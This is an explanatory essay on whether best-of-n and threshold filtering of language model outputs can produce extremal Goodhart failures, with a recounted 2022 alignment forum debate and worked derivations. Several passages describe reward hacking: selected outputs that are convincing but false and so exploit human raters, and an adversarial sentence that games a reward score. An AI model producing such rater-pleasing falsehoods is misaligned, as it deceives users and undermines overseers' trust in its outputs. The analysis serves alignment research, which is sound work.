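# Whether strong output filtering can itself produce extremal Goodhart failures

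## What is output filtering, and why is its safety disputed?

Output filtering is a way of getting better text from a language model without changing the model. Someone samples many outputs for one prompt, scores each of them, and keeps only those with high scores. This works because a language model's word choices are partly random, so its answers to the same question vary in quality. Any problem would come from the score, which is only a proxy for what the person wanted. Researchers disagree about whether selecting hard for high scores can, by itself, stop those scores from indicating better outputs, so that a strict filter keeps outputs no better than a mild one would have kept, or worse ones.

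Suppose a patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. A model writes 100 draft answers, and a rater keeps the one she likes best. The patient wants a correct and useful answer, which is the true objective, V. The rater can only judge the drafts by her own approval, which is the proxy score, U, a measurable stand-in for V. The model that wrote the drafts is called the base model, and it stays unchanged. Having a person read 100 drafts for every question is impractical, so developers replace the rater with a reward model, a second model that scores outputs, often by predicting what people would prefer.

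The true objective, V, can be vaguer than its mathematical symbol suggests. In mathematics or programming, a developer can sometimes check an answer directly and select on V itself. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in a preprint, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, that most real uses allow no such check. They also doubt that a numerical "true reward" exists where the only evidence is that people preferred one answer to another, so they measure how often a selected answer beats a random one from the base model. Most of what follows requires only that some answers are more useful than others.

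The patient's 100 drafts are an example of best-of-n, which samples n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The method is widely used, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), another preprint, cites work on it going back to 2020. A threshold filter instead fixes a score in advance, such as the one that only 1% of the base model's outputs exceed, and returns a random output that scores above it. The best of 100 drafts will fall short of that threshold in about 37% of batches and land far above it in some others.

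Selection pressure is how strongly a filter selects among outputs. It can be expressed as the number of samples, n, as the fraction of outputs kept, or as the KL divergence from the base model, which measures in nats how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n, the KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so a small divergence can correspond to a very large number of samples.

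### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in his writing on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four separate mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant restated them more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

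Regressional Goodhart is the mildest type and the one nobody can avoid. It occurs when an output's score U is its true value V plus noise X. An output with a very high U will probably have both a high V and a high X, so its true value tends to fall short of its score. In Garrabrant's basketball example, height helps a player, but the best player he could name was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. A coach who picks by height alone gets better players than one who picks at random, but they tend to be worse than their height suggests.

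In extremal Goodhart, the proxy takes an extreme value, where conditions may be very different from those in which people observed the correlation. Our coach could improve the team for a good while by raising the height requirement, but if he raised it far enough, only Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", would qualify. Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

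The right way to choose an output depends on which of these two failures a filter suffers from. If the only problem is regressional, Garrabrant notes, one should still take the option with the highest proxy score, since it remains the best bet even though it will turn out worse than its score suggests. If the problem is extremal, one should take an option with a high score, but not one so high that it comes from a drastically different domain. A developer who faces only regressional error therefore wastes computing time at worst by sampling more, but under extremal failure the extra samples can do damage.

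Manheim and Garrabrant give two routes to extremal failure. In model insufficiency, someone learns a relation that is roughly right over the observed range, and selection then moves to a region where the neglected terms matter. In a change of regime, the relation itself differs past some point. In this report's notation, the true value V equals the score U plus x when U is at or below a threshold a, and U plus y above it. If a is 10, x is 0 and y is −5, an output scoring 9 has a true value of 9, while one scoring 11 has a true value of 6. One of their examples is an instrument that gives wrong readings in winds stronger than it was designed for.

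Reward models may suffer from model insufficiency. Sriraman and Block assume that a reward model agrees with the true objective on samples from the base model, because it learns from "typical" outputs. But the highest-scoring of ten thousand samples is not typical, even though it also comes from the base model.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy and a goal are correlated, but someone raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. In Garrabrant's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players tend to be tall, and takes up basketball. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goal who learns what the proxy is and games it, as when aspiring professional players lie about their height.

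The relevant difference between causal Goodhart failure and the other kinds is that it requires an intervention. Garrabrant writes that it goes away when one samples a world where the proxy is high instead of making the proxy high. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same distinction. In their model, a regulator permits only states where the metric is at least some threshold c, which is effectively a threshold filter. This selection is enough for regressional and extremal failure, but causal failure requires someone to act on the system. They also caution that a mistaken view of causation can do harm even under pure selection, through extremal failure or worse regressional failure.

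### The exchange of December 2022

The dispute over filtering took its present form in the comments on a 2022 AI Alignment Forum post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*. The post tries to separate several arguments about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer adjusts a model's weights so that it produces more of what an overseer rates highly. Shlegeris compared RLHF with other ways of getting useful work from a model, such as generating 100 outputs and having a different model select the best. He did not think RLHF seemed worse than these. He noted that many commenters disagreed, but said he had found none of their arguments compelling.

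David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, answered with an argument in four steps and asked Shlegeris where it went wrong.

1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. Raters approve of an impressive-looking fabrication much more than of "I don't know".
2. A model that has learned to predict Internet text keeps some of the correlations in that text between the features raters go by, such as looking well reasoned, and the features they care about, such as being coherent and agreeing with the rest of what people have written.
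3. Reinforcement learning puts pressure on these correlations and breaks them in favour of the features raters go by.
4. Filtering happens after the text exists. It optimises while preserving the correlations, so an output that passes is more likely to have the quality the raters thought they were selecting for.

The last two steps apply Garrabrant's distinction between intervening and sampling to language models. In human writing, text that looks well reasoned is more likely than other text to be well reasoned. Selecting the best-looking samples from a model of that writing therefore also selects for good reasoning, whereas retraining the model may produce only the appearance of it.

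Shlegeris accepted the first two steps and was unsure of the others. His doubt was about RLHF as developers actually run it, with a penalty on KL divergence that keeps the trained model close to the base model. In theory, this produces the base model's distribution with extra weight on answers the overseer likes, and he could not see why that should lead to more causal failure than best-of-n. He later said more generally that nobody can tell which method does worse at a given score without further assumptions about how overseer scores and true usefulness are jointly distributed.

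Erik Jenner, another alignment researcher, disputed the other half of the argument, that filtering preserves correlations. He was not sure that steps 3 and 4 could both hold if both methods had to reach the same proxy score. He wrote that sufficiently strong filtering can also destroy correlations, through extremal Goodhart. He suspected that filtering only seems safer because people almost never filter hard enough to get outputs that raters would like as much as a fine-tuned model's, probably because that would take too much sampling. If he is right, filtering's good record comes from weak filtering and is little evidence about the safety of filters strong enough to replace training.

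Davidad's reply depended on which answers can exist. If every possible answer is plotted by how much people approve of it and how useful it is, the points fill an area called the feasible region. On his account, extremal Goodhart needs a region whose boundary slants, so that a point with the highest U cannot also have the highest V. Garrabrant's mathematical example, a correlated normal distribution cut off at a circular boundary, has such a shape. But davidad expected the region for approved and useful answers to be close to a Cartesian product, roughly a rectangle in which every level of approval occurs with every level of usefulness. Some maximally approved answers would then be maximally useful, though he granted that others would be minimally useful.

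He made an exception for truths about what is useful that humans cannot be convinced of. He accepted answers that pretend otherwise, because he thought the loss was small enough for near-term help with alignment research, the limited job he had in mind. He would not have trusted the same reasoning for a system to which people hand over the whole future. He was also not optimistic about filtering as an alignment scheme in general. He expected regressional failure in any case, though perhaps a manageable amount because humans wrote the training text, and possibly adversarial failure in the long run. He claimed that causal Goodhart is a huge problem for RLHF but not for equally powerful filtering.

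Davidad's condition for extremal failure is stricter than the definition he was using, Garrabrant's, which doesn't require a slanting boundary. It is enough that very high scores are rare and that the few outputs with those scores happen to be bad, which can be true without affecting the overall correlation. If the feasible region is rectangular, excellent and highly approved answers exist, but the base model may rarely write them.

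Jenner's reply raised nearly the same issue. He conceded that causal Goodhart was a good point and that RLHF now seemed to him worse than filtering, though he could not say how much worse, or how bad filtering itself was. He suggested that perhaps the simplest answer that looks good to people tends to be false. Raters may prefer simple answers because they feel surer when judging them. The most approved answers would then be bad even if humans were capable of accepting the truth, as long as a false answer convinced them somewhat more than the true one. In the example of the patient with two medicines, a rater might prefer a flat "yes, that's fine" to a correct answer with three conditions. In that case filtering and RLHF would both do badly, and it would hardly matter which was technically worse.

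Jenner thought the key question was how much selection pressure the filter applies. He found extremal problems quite plausible if the pressure is strong enough. But one may not need the single most compelling answer, and he agreed with davidad if a milder filter is sufficient.

Jenner also gave an example of why the same amount of optimization pressure can do different amounts of damage. In it, the proxy and the goal are positively correlated and normally distributed. If you draw 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest proxy value, its goal value will very likely be unusually high too. You could instead change the distribution so that a typical draw has a proxy value as high as the old 99.9th percentile. If that change only shifts the proxy's mean, the goal does not improve at all. He was "pretty unsure" which kind of change RLHF makes in a real model. He had also become less confident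 in his earlier concession, because he had made it without considering the theoretical effect of the KL penalty. Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a related toy model out of submodules for truth and persuasion. Marks doubted that it had much to do with the failures seen in RLHF, partly because best-of-n also shows extremal failures, which the toy model did not cover.

An example from Lawrence Chan shows how much the safety of filtering depends on optimization pressure. In it, a million ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence scores 100,000 by mistake. A threshold filter set at 99 lets through about 10,000 ordinary sentences along with the adversarial one, so it returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries. Chan meant this as a point in favour of filtering, since it is very hard to set a KL penalty that keeps training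 from settling on the adversarial sentence. But best-of-n does worse in the same example when n is high. If every sentence is equally likely, a million samples will include the adversarial sentence about 63% of the time, and best-of-n will select it whenever it is included.

Nobody draws a million samples to answer a patient's question. Chan similarly observed that training regularly finds text 30 nats or more from the base model, but nobody will ever run best-of-n with the matching n, about ten trillion. He added that a filter of that strength is "not clearly safe either".

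Shlegeris had meanwhile asked whether extremal Goodhart is any more of a problem for reinforcement learning than for conditioning, meaning restricting the base model's outputs to those with high scores, as a threshold filter does. Davidad thought it was equally a problem for both. Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, suggested that conditioning might be worse, because training can reach a high score by changing the mechanism that produces the text, whereas conditioning has to sample more and more extreme outputs. So if every failure must be classed as either causal or extremal, filtering should have more of the extremal kind. Shah hedged this with an "idk" and said that he mostly did not want to classify failures that way. His suggestion is still in some tension with the four-step argument, because leaving the mechanism alone protects filtering from causal failure but also makes it reach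 high scores through extreme outputs.

A follow-up post a week later, *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good* (2022), sided with davidad but conceded part of Jenner's point. It recommends conditioning on a high score that humans still reach regularly, because the resulting text exploits raters less than the maximum-score text would. Some exploitation remains, and it increases as the required score becomes more extreme.

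### Three questions that the exchange ran together

Mathematics and constructed examples can settle whether filtering can, in principle, produce extremal failure when the base model is unchanged, given some assumption about how U and V are jointly distributed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true value may change as selection gets stronger: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Davidad's rectangle and Garrabrant's circular boundary also concern whether such failure is possible.

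Researchers are still studying whether output filtering causes extremal Goodhart failures at the selection pressures people use. A failure that sets in at ten trillion samples would not affect best-of-100 sampling. Jenner and davidad could agree entirely about the mathematics and still disagree about this question, and only measurements on actual models and reward models can help answer it. *Whether or Where?*, a preprint from October 2026, separates whether the top-scoring outputs go bad from how many samples it takes before that does harm.

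The dispute also concerns whether human approval is a proxy of the dangerous kind. Shlegeris had cited experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which the relation between a proxy reward model's score and a better "gold" score was similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Davidad read these experiments as comparing a learned reward with the human click of approval that it imitates. He was worried about how far that approval departs from the verdict a whole research group would reach on one answer with unlimited time and assistance. A rater would approve Jenner's simple, convincing, false answers and the group would reject them, so even a perfect copy of the rater's approval would let them through.

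## Does a weaker correlation among selected outputs mean worse outputs?

Jenner wrote that strong filtering can destroy correlations, while davidad wrote that filtering preserves them. Jenner's claim is literally true of most filters, including very effective ones, because score and true value are usually less correlated among the high-scoring outputs a developer keeps than among all outputs. But someone who says that filtering destroys the correlation may mean something worse, that stricter filtering stops raising the true value (a plateau) or lowers it (a decline). Only a decline makes a strict filter return worse outputs than a mild one.

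### Why the correlation drops

Statisticians call the loss of correlation inside a selected group range restriction. Tran's *Robustness of Two Formulas to Correct Pearson Correlation for Restriction of Range* describes the standard setting, in which an employer or university selects candidates by a test and somebody later wants to know how well the test predicts performance among those selected. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* uses real data from 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. The correlation between the two scores is 0.66 over the whole sample but 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, even though the tests are the same and only the group of people has changed.

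Let ρ be the correlation among all outputs, and let s be the standard deviation of the score among the kept outputs, divided by its standard deviation among all outputs. The correlation r among the kept outputs is then

r = ρs / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²s²).

R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the same formula rearranged to recover ρ from r, under the name "Thorndike Case 2". *Direct Selection* credits the correction to Pearson in 1903. The correction requires a straight-line relation between the two variables, with equal scatter around the line everywhere. Real data satisfy this only roughly, but in the admissions example, where s is 0.51, the formula gives 0.41, close to the observed 0.43.

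Now suppose that the proxy score U and the true value V both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. A threshold filter keeps the top 1% by score, which means every output with U above 2.33. Among these, U has a mean of 2.67 and a standard deviation of only 0.31, so

r = (0.8 × 0.31) / √(0.36 + 0.64 × 0.31²) ≈ 0.38.

The correlation is less than half as strong among the kept outputs as among all outputs, but the kept outputs' average true value is 0.8 × 2.67, or about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. An output that good would be better than about 98% of what the base model writes.

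The correlation drops because it depends on how widely the scores vary, and the kept outputs have nearly equal scores. Each extra point of U still comes with 0.8 extra points of V on average, both inside and outside the top 1%, and the scatter of V around that line is still 0.6. Because U varies so little among the kept outputs, this scatter accounts for most of the differences in their true value. Extremal Goodhart would require the relation between U and V to change at high scores, which it doesn't. The kept outputs have an average V of 2.13 against an average U of 2.67, but that gap is regressional Goodhart.

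In the same example, stricter filters lower the correlation and raise the true value together:

| Fraction kept | Correlation among kept outputs | Average true value (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Top 50% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Top 10% | 0.48 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | 0.38 | 2.13 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.33 | 2.69 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that for normally distributed values the correlation tends to zero as the kept fraction shrinks, though extremely slowly. If the correlation starts at 0.8, a filter would have to keep about one output in 10^38 to bring it down to 0.1. No one could run such a filter, but the outputs it kept would have an average true value more than 10 standard deviations above the mean, so even in theory the weaker correlation does not make the selected outputs worse in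 this case.

### Plateau and decline

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They study both using the correlation between the measure and the goal within the top fraction, which is near zero in the weak case and negative in the strong case. However, a correlation near zero does not reliably show that further optimization is useless. In the normal example, the correlation can shrink towards zero while harder selection keeps improving the goal.

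They also give an example of a true plateau, in which true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the score adds an independent, exponentially distributed error. The overall correlation is again 0.8. Once the filter keeps no more than the top 21%, the correlation among the kept outputs is exactly zero, and their average true value stays at 0.79 whether the filter keeps the top 20% or the top 0.01%. That is much better than the 0.5 average of a random output, but making the filter stricter requires more samples and brings no further benefit.

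A negative correlation is more serious than a weaker positive one. If the higher-scoring outputs among those kept tend to be worse, at least some stricter threshold would return worse outputs than the present one. The kept outputs may still be far better than random ones, since the correlation among them is evidence about what further filtering would do and doesn't show how good they already are.

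A developer therefore has to compare the average true value of the selected outputs at different strengths of selection to find out whether filtering lowers it. This comparison requires a measure of strength that applies to different kinds of filter.

### Measuring selection pressure

KL divergence is one measure of how far the filter shifts the distribution of outputs from the base model's. It is the average, over the outputs that the filter returns, of the logarithm of a ratio: the output's probability under the filter divided by its probability under the base model.

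A threshold filter that keeps a fraction q of outputs makes each surviving output 1/q times as likely as before. The logarithm of that ratio is log(1/q), or −log q, for every surviving output, so the average is the same. It is 2.3 nats when the filter keeps the top 10% and 4.6 nats when it keeps the top 1%.

OpenAI explains in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law that the same result holds for any subset of outputs. A filter that kept the worst 1% would also have a divergence of 4.6 nats. KL divergence therefore doesn't show whether selection has improved the outputs.

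For best-of-n, researchers commonly use the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Threshold filters with the same divergences would keep about 53%, 4.2% and 0.27% of outputs. According to OpenAI, reaching 10 nats requires around 60,000 samples.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2024) disproves the common claim that the formula is exact and shows that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. With a large n, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time. This roughly doubles that output's probability and brings the KL divergence from the original model close to log 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence can't exceed that however many samples are drawn, but the formula gives 5.91 nats at n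 = 1,000 and grows without limit.

The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among its n samples. More precisely, n² times the probability of the most likely output should be well below 1. The 100 drafts written for the patient with two medicines probably meet this condition if each is a paragraph long. If the model can answer only "yes" or "no", 100 samples don't meet it, and the true selection pressure is much lower than the formula gives.

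### From the calibration curve to best-of-n

Predicting the quality of a filter's outputs from its strength requires knowing how good outputs are at each level of the score. The calibration curve Q(u) gives the average true value of outputs at quantile u. An output's quantile is the share of the base model's outputs that score below it, so an output at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of them.

With a threshold filter, the average true value of the kept outputs is the average of Q over the kept range. The filter's gain over not filtering is this average minus the average true value of a random output.

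Best-of-n takes one more step. Suppose for simplicity that no two outputs have equal scores. A random output is then equally likely to fall at any quantile between 0 and 1. The winner among n samples falls below quantile u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. The samples are independent, so once the winner's quantile is known, the losing samples reveal nothing more about the winner's true value, and its average is still Q(u). If V(n) is the average true value of the output that best-of-n returns, then

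V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Best-of-n returns a weighted average of the calibration curve, and the weights move towards the top as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* used this representation in 2025, and the October 2026 preprint *Whether or Where?* builds on it.

The weights shift quickly toward the top scores as the number of samples grows. With 10 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% of the base distribution about 10% of the time. With 100 samples, this rises to 63%, and with 1,000 it happens in all but about one case in 23,000. A fault confined to the top 1% of scores therefore affects few results when selecting the best of 10, but nearly all when selecting the best of 1,000.

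The KL formula also follows from this density. The logarithm of n·uⁿ⁻¹ is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n over the winners.

The identity for V(n) does not include the scores themselves, because best-of-n uses them only to decide which output ranks first. If a developer doubled every score, or replaced positive scores with their logarithms, best-of-n would select the same outputs and V(n) would stay the same. Chan's adversarial sentence is no more dangerous to best-of-n with a score of 100,000 than it would be with 101, just above the ordinary sentences, because best-of-n would return it equally often.

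### When more samples can make the result worse

*Whether or Where?* derives a second identity, for the value of one extra sample:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

Here dQ(u) is the small change in the calibration curve Q at u. An extra sample changes the result only if it outscores the best one so far. The winner then moves to a higher quantile, and the expected true value changes by the difference in Q between the two quantiles. The move crosses a given quantile u if the old winner lies below u, which has probability uⁿ, and the new sample lies above it, which has probability 1 − u. The product of these probabilities is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of adding a sample to 99 others depends mostly on the shape of Q around the 99th percentile.

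None of these weights is negative, so an extra sample can lower the expected true value only if the calibration curve Q falls somewhere. In the normal example, Q always rises, so V(n) keeps rising as n grows, from about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean at n = 100 to 2.6 at n = 1,000. Q can fall if only some combinations of score and value are possible, or if the score has certain kinds of error.

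The preprint's shape-transfer theorem is more general. It states that V(n) has no more turning points than the calibration curve Q, though it may have fewer. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) also has a single peak. Each extra sample shifts weight from the rising part of Q to the falling part, so once another sample has stopped helping, no later one will help. If Q keeps falling all the way to its upper end, the best n is finite. As n grows, V(n) approaches the value of Q at that end.

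A small example shows how large the damage can be. Let usefulness run from 0 to 1, and let Q(u) = u up to the 99th percentile, so that higher-scoring outputs are steadily more useful. Above that point, let Q drop to 0.3 and stay there. A curve like this could arise if Jenner's simple, convincing, false answers made up most of the top 1%. The integral then has two parts, one for winners below the 99th percentile and one for winners above it:

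V(n) = n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.3 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

| Samples, n | V(n) | V(n) if Q had kept rising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Average usefulness peaks at 0.844, when n = 12. Beyond about 125 samples, best-of-n does worse than picking an output at random, although the selected output's score keeps rising. This is overoptimization without any change to the base model. If calibration curves can have this shape, the example shows that such overoptimization is possible, which davidad and Jenner left as an open question.

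A test of the overall correlation would not detect the problem, because the faulty outputs are too few to affect it. If each output has exactly the average usefulness for its quantile, the correlation between quantile and usefulness over the whole base distribution is 0.97 in this example, compared with 0.8 in the normal example, where filtering never does harm.

The correlation inside the top 1% is also a poor guide to the quality of the selected outputs. It is zero here, because the top of the curve is flat, as it was on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plateau. But the outputs kept on the plateau had an average true value of 0.79, compared with 0.5 for random outputs and 0.3 for the outputs kept here.

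KL divergence doesn't determine how useful the outputs are either. A threshold filter that keeps the top 10% has a divergence of 2.3 nats, and its outputs have an average usefulness of 0.88. Best-of-26 has nearly the same divergence but averages only 0.80, because it takes more of its outputs from the faulty top 1%. The order reverses when the threshold filter keeps only the top 1%. It then averages 0.30, while best-of-271, which has about the same divergence, averages 0.35 because some of its batches contain no output from the top 1%.

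### Curves with several turns

Real calibration curves may have more than one peak. *Whether or Where?* gives a plausible cause: if a set of prompts includes an easy group, whose curve peaks early, and a hard group, whose curve peaks late, the average curve can change direction several times.

This possibility conflicts with a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, which states that V(n) has at most one turning point whenever the true reward is bounded and nonnegative. That claim is too strong. Suppose outputs are useless (0) below the median, perfect (1) from the median to the 99th percentile, useless again from there to the 99.99th, and perfect above that. V(n) then rises to about 0.93 at n = 6, falls to 0.06 at n = 500 and recovers to 0.99 at n = 50,000, so it has two turning points. The theorem needs a condition on the shape of Q, which the later preprint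 supplies.

The condition matters when choosing the best number of samples. If the curve has a single peak, a developer can stop at the first n where one more sample does not help. Following that rule on a curve with several peaks may mean stopping at a minor one. A decline may also be temporary, although a developer who sees one at n = 500 would have little reason to draw 50,000 samples in the hope of a recovery.

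### What a measured curve can rule out

Developers can estimate V(n) without running best-of-n separately for each n. They sample a pool of K outputs for a prompt, rank them by score and check the true value of each one. They then average the true value of the top-scoring output over every possible choice of n outputs from the pool. The output with the jth lowest score is the top scorer in a fraction C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n) of these choices, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One pool therefore gives an estimate for every n up to K. OpenAI describes this method as more efficient than repeated runs because it uses every sample many times.

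*Whether or Where?* proves that the shape-transfer theorem holds exactly for such a pool. Every turn in the measured best-of-n curve has a matching turn in the true values of the pool's outputs when the outputs are ordered by score. But chance can produce these turns in both, so a dip in one small pool does not show that the underlying calibration curve turns down.

A measured curve that keeps rising is also weak evidence about larger n. The preprint proves that if two calibration curves are identical except in the top fraction δ of scores, their values of V(n) can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of true value, which is never more than nδ times that range. If the top 0.01% of outputs were all useless, they could lower the best-of-100 result by at most 1% of the range, too little for most experiments to detect. At n = 10,000, the same outputs could lower the result by up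 to 63% of the range.

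## How can a limit on what is possible turn selection against the goal?

Harder selection can lower the average true value only if the calibration curve Q falls somewhere. Q could fall if some combinations of score and true value are impossible. If no output can have both a very high score and a very high true value, a filter that accepts only the highest scores will return outputs with a lower true value than a milder filter would.

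*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a small mathematical example. Garrabrant starts with a proxy U and a goal V that follow a correlated normal distribution, and discards every point outside a circle around the average. He then draws samples from the remaining disc and picks the one with the largest U. As the number of samples grows, the chosen point at first improves in both U and V. With enough samples, it ends up near the point on the circle where U is largest. V is zero there, the same as the average for a random draw.

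Garrabrant writes the condition for staying inside the circle as U² + V² < n and puts the final point near U = n. That circle has radius √n, so the final point should be near U = √n. The slip doesn't affect his argument. Below, R is the circle's radius, and n is again the number of samples.

### The disc in numbers

Garrabrant gives no figures, but we can calculate some from the normal example in the previous section. U and V again have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the circle has radius 3. Removing the outputs outside the circle excludes only about 2.7% of the total and lowers the overall correlation to about 0.77, so someone looking at ordinary outputs would hardly notice the limit.

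Consider all the outputs with one particular score, u. Without the circle, their true values would follow a bell curve with mean 0.8u and standard deviation 0.6. The circle allows only true values between −h and h, where h = √(9 − u²). The average true value at score u is therefore the mean of a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with part of its range removed:

average V = 0.8u − 0.6 × φ(b)/Φ(b), where b = (h − 0.8u)/0.6.

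Here φ(b) is the height of the standard normal curve at b, and Φ(b) is the area under it to the left of b. (The formula leaves out the lower cut at −h, which has no visible effect until u is almost 3.)

At a score of 2.5, for example, the bell curve is centred on a true value of 2.0, but the circle caps the true value at 1.66. b is therefore −0.57, and the average true value is 2.0 − 0.6 × 1.19 = 1.28.

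| Score, U | Share of outputs scoring at least this | Average V at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 7 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 18 | 1.18 |
| 2.0 | 1 in 85 | 1.44 |
| 2.1 | 1 in 130 | 1.45 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.28 |
| 2.8 | 1 in 90,000 | 0.85 |
| 2.9 | 1 in a million | 0.58 |
| 3.0 | the limit | 0 |

A higher score moves the centre of the bell curve up, because U and V are correlated, but it also narrows the range of true values that the circle allows. Below a score of about 1.5, the circle cuts off almost nothing, so V rises on average by nearly 0.8 for each point of U. By 2.1 the two effects balance. Beyond 2.34 even the centre of the bell curve lies outside the circle, so the remaining outputs all have unusually low true values for their score. At U = 3 the circle allows only one point, where the true value is zero.

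The circle also makes very high scores much rarer. About 1 output in 390 scores above 2.8 in the full normal distribution, compared with 1 in 90,000 inside the circle. Nearly all of the high-scoring outputs that the circle removes scored high because they were good, and the few that remain are mediocre.

Best-of-n averages over this curve. The average true value of the selected output is about 1.1 with 10 samples and peaks at about 1.4 with slightly more than 100. It then falls to 1.3 with 1,000 samples, 1.0 with 10,000 and 0.5 with a million. A threshold filter does best when it keeps roughly the top 1.5% of outputs.

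This fits the kind of extremal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. A straight line fitted to all the outputs in the disc would have a slope of about 0.77 and would be nearly right for the great majority of them. At a score of 2.8, it would predict a true value of about 2.2, while the actual average is 0.85. The line misses a bend in the relationship between score and true value, because very few outputs are extreme enough to show it. The way the base model writes does not change at that score.

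The radius strongly affects how soon the bend matters. With a radius of 4, the average V peaks at a score of 2.88, which about 1 in 1,100 outputs reaches. With a radius of 5, it peaks at 3.66, which about 1 in 15,000 reaches. The number of samples at which selection turns harmful grows roughly as the exponential of 0.3R². Knowing that such a limit exists, without knowing the radius, is therefore almost no help in judging whether best-of-100 is safe.

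Even with a radius of 3, filtering a million samples still gives a better output on average than taking one sample. The average falls to that of a random output only as the number of samples goes to infinity. A developer who filtered too hard would waste a lot of computing and lose the benefit of filtering, but the outputs would be no worse on average than with no filter.

That floor comes from where Garrabrant placed the circle. Suppose its centre moves down to V = −1 and the normal distribution stays where it was. A random output now has an average true value of about −0.10. As the score rises, the average true value peaks at about 0.95, at a score that roughly 1 output in 60 reaches, and then falls towards −1, because the rightmost point of the circle now has a true value of −1. In this version, sufficiently hard selection is worse than none, but the average drops below that of a random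 output only at scores that fewer than 1 output in 10 million reaches.

### Which boundaries do harm

Suppose that scores have a maximum, that only one feasible combination of U and V reaches it, and that the base model occasionally writes outputs close to that combination. Then, as n grows, the average true value from best-of-n approaches the true value at that combination. Harder selection must become harmful at some stage if a milder filter gives a higher average true value than this. If even a random output does better on average, hard enough selection is worse than not filtering.

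Davidad's condition for extremal failure, that the highest U rules out the highest V, is too weak to guarantee harm. The same normal distribution, with other boundaries that also stop U at 3, shows why:

| Boundary | V where U is highest | Effect of ever harder selection |
|---|---|---|
| Square with sides at −3 and 3 | 2.23 on average | Keeps helping |
| Ellipse tilted along the correlation | 2.40 | Keeps helping |
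| Circle centred on V = 0 | 0 | Helps, then harms, down to the random average |
| Circle centred on V = −1 | −1 | Helps, then harms, to below the random average |

The square is davidad's rectangle. Many outputs share the top score there, so the result depends on how often the base model writes each of them. With normally distributed outputs most of them are good, and selection helps all the way. (Errors in the score can spoil the top outputs even when every combination is possible, but that is a separate mechanism.)

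The ellipse, a curve along which the normal distribution has constant density, meets davidad's condition for danger but does no harm. Its highest-scoring point has a true value of 2.4, while other points on it reach 3, so the top-scoring output is not the best one possible. But at every score, the ellipse cuts the bell curve of V equally on both sides, so the average V stays at exactly 0.8u up to the highest possible score. Taking the top-scoring output therefore remains the best policy available.

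A slanting boundary turns selection against the goal only if it removes more of the good high-scoring outputs than of the bad ones, and by enough to outweigh the correlation.

### Why scarce resources create such boundaries

Garrabrant's circle is abstract, and he gives no reason why real outcomes should lie inside one. The usual reason is that a proxy and the other things people care about compete for the same limited resource.

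In a familiar story about Soviet planning, factories were judged on the number of nails they produced, so they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. A factory that wastes steel can make more nails without making them smaller. Once it wastes none, it can make more only by making them smaller. Even then, making more nails may help for a while if the factory had been making too few nails of needlessly high quality. It does harm once the nails are smaller than customers would choose.

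A written answer can involve a similar trade-off. Suppose each draft of the patient's answer has clarity p and completeness c, and the draft's length limits how much of both it can have. Neither can be negative, and p² + c² can be at most 1. Usefulness is p + c, but the rater scores only clarity. Suppose also that the base model writes every permitted combination equally often.

Clarity is then a reasonable proxy. Its correlation with usefulness is 0.59, and a random draft has an average usefulness of 0.85. At clarity p, completeness is equally likely to be anything from zero to √(1 − p²), so average usefulness is

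p + √(1 − p²)/2.

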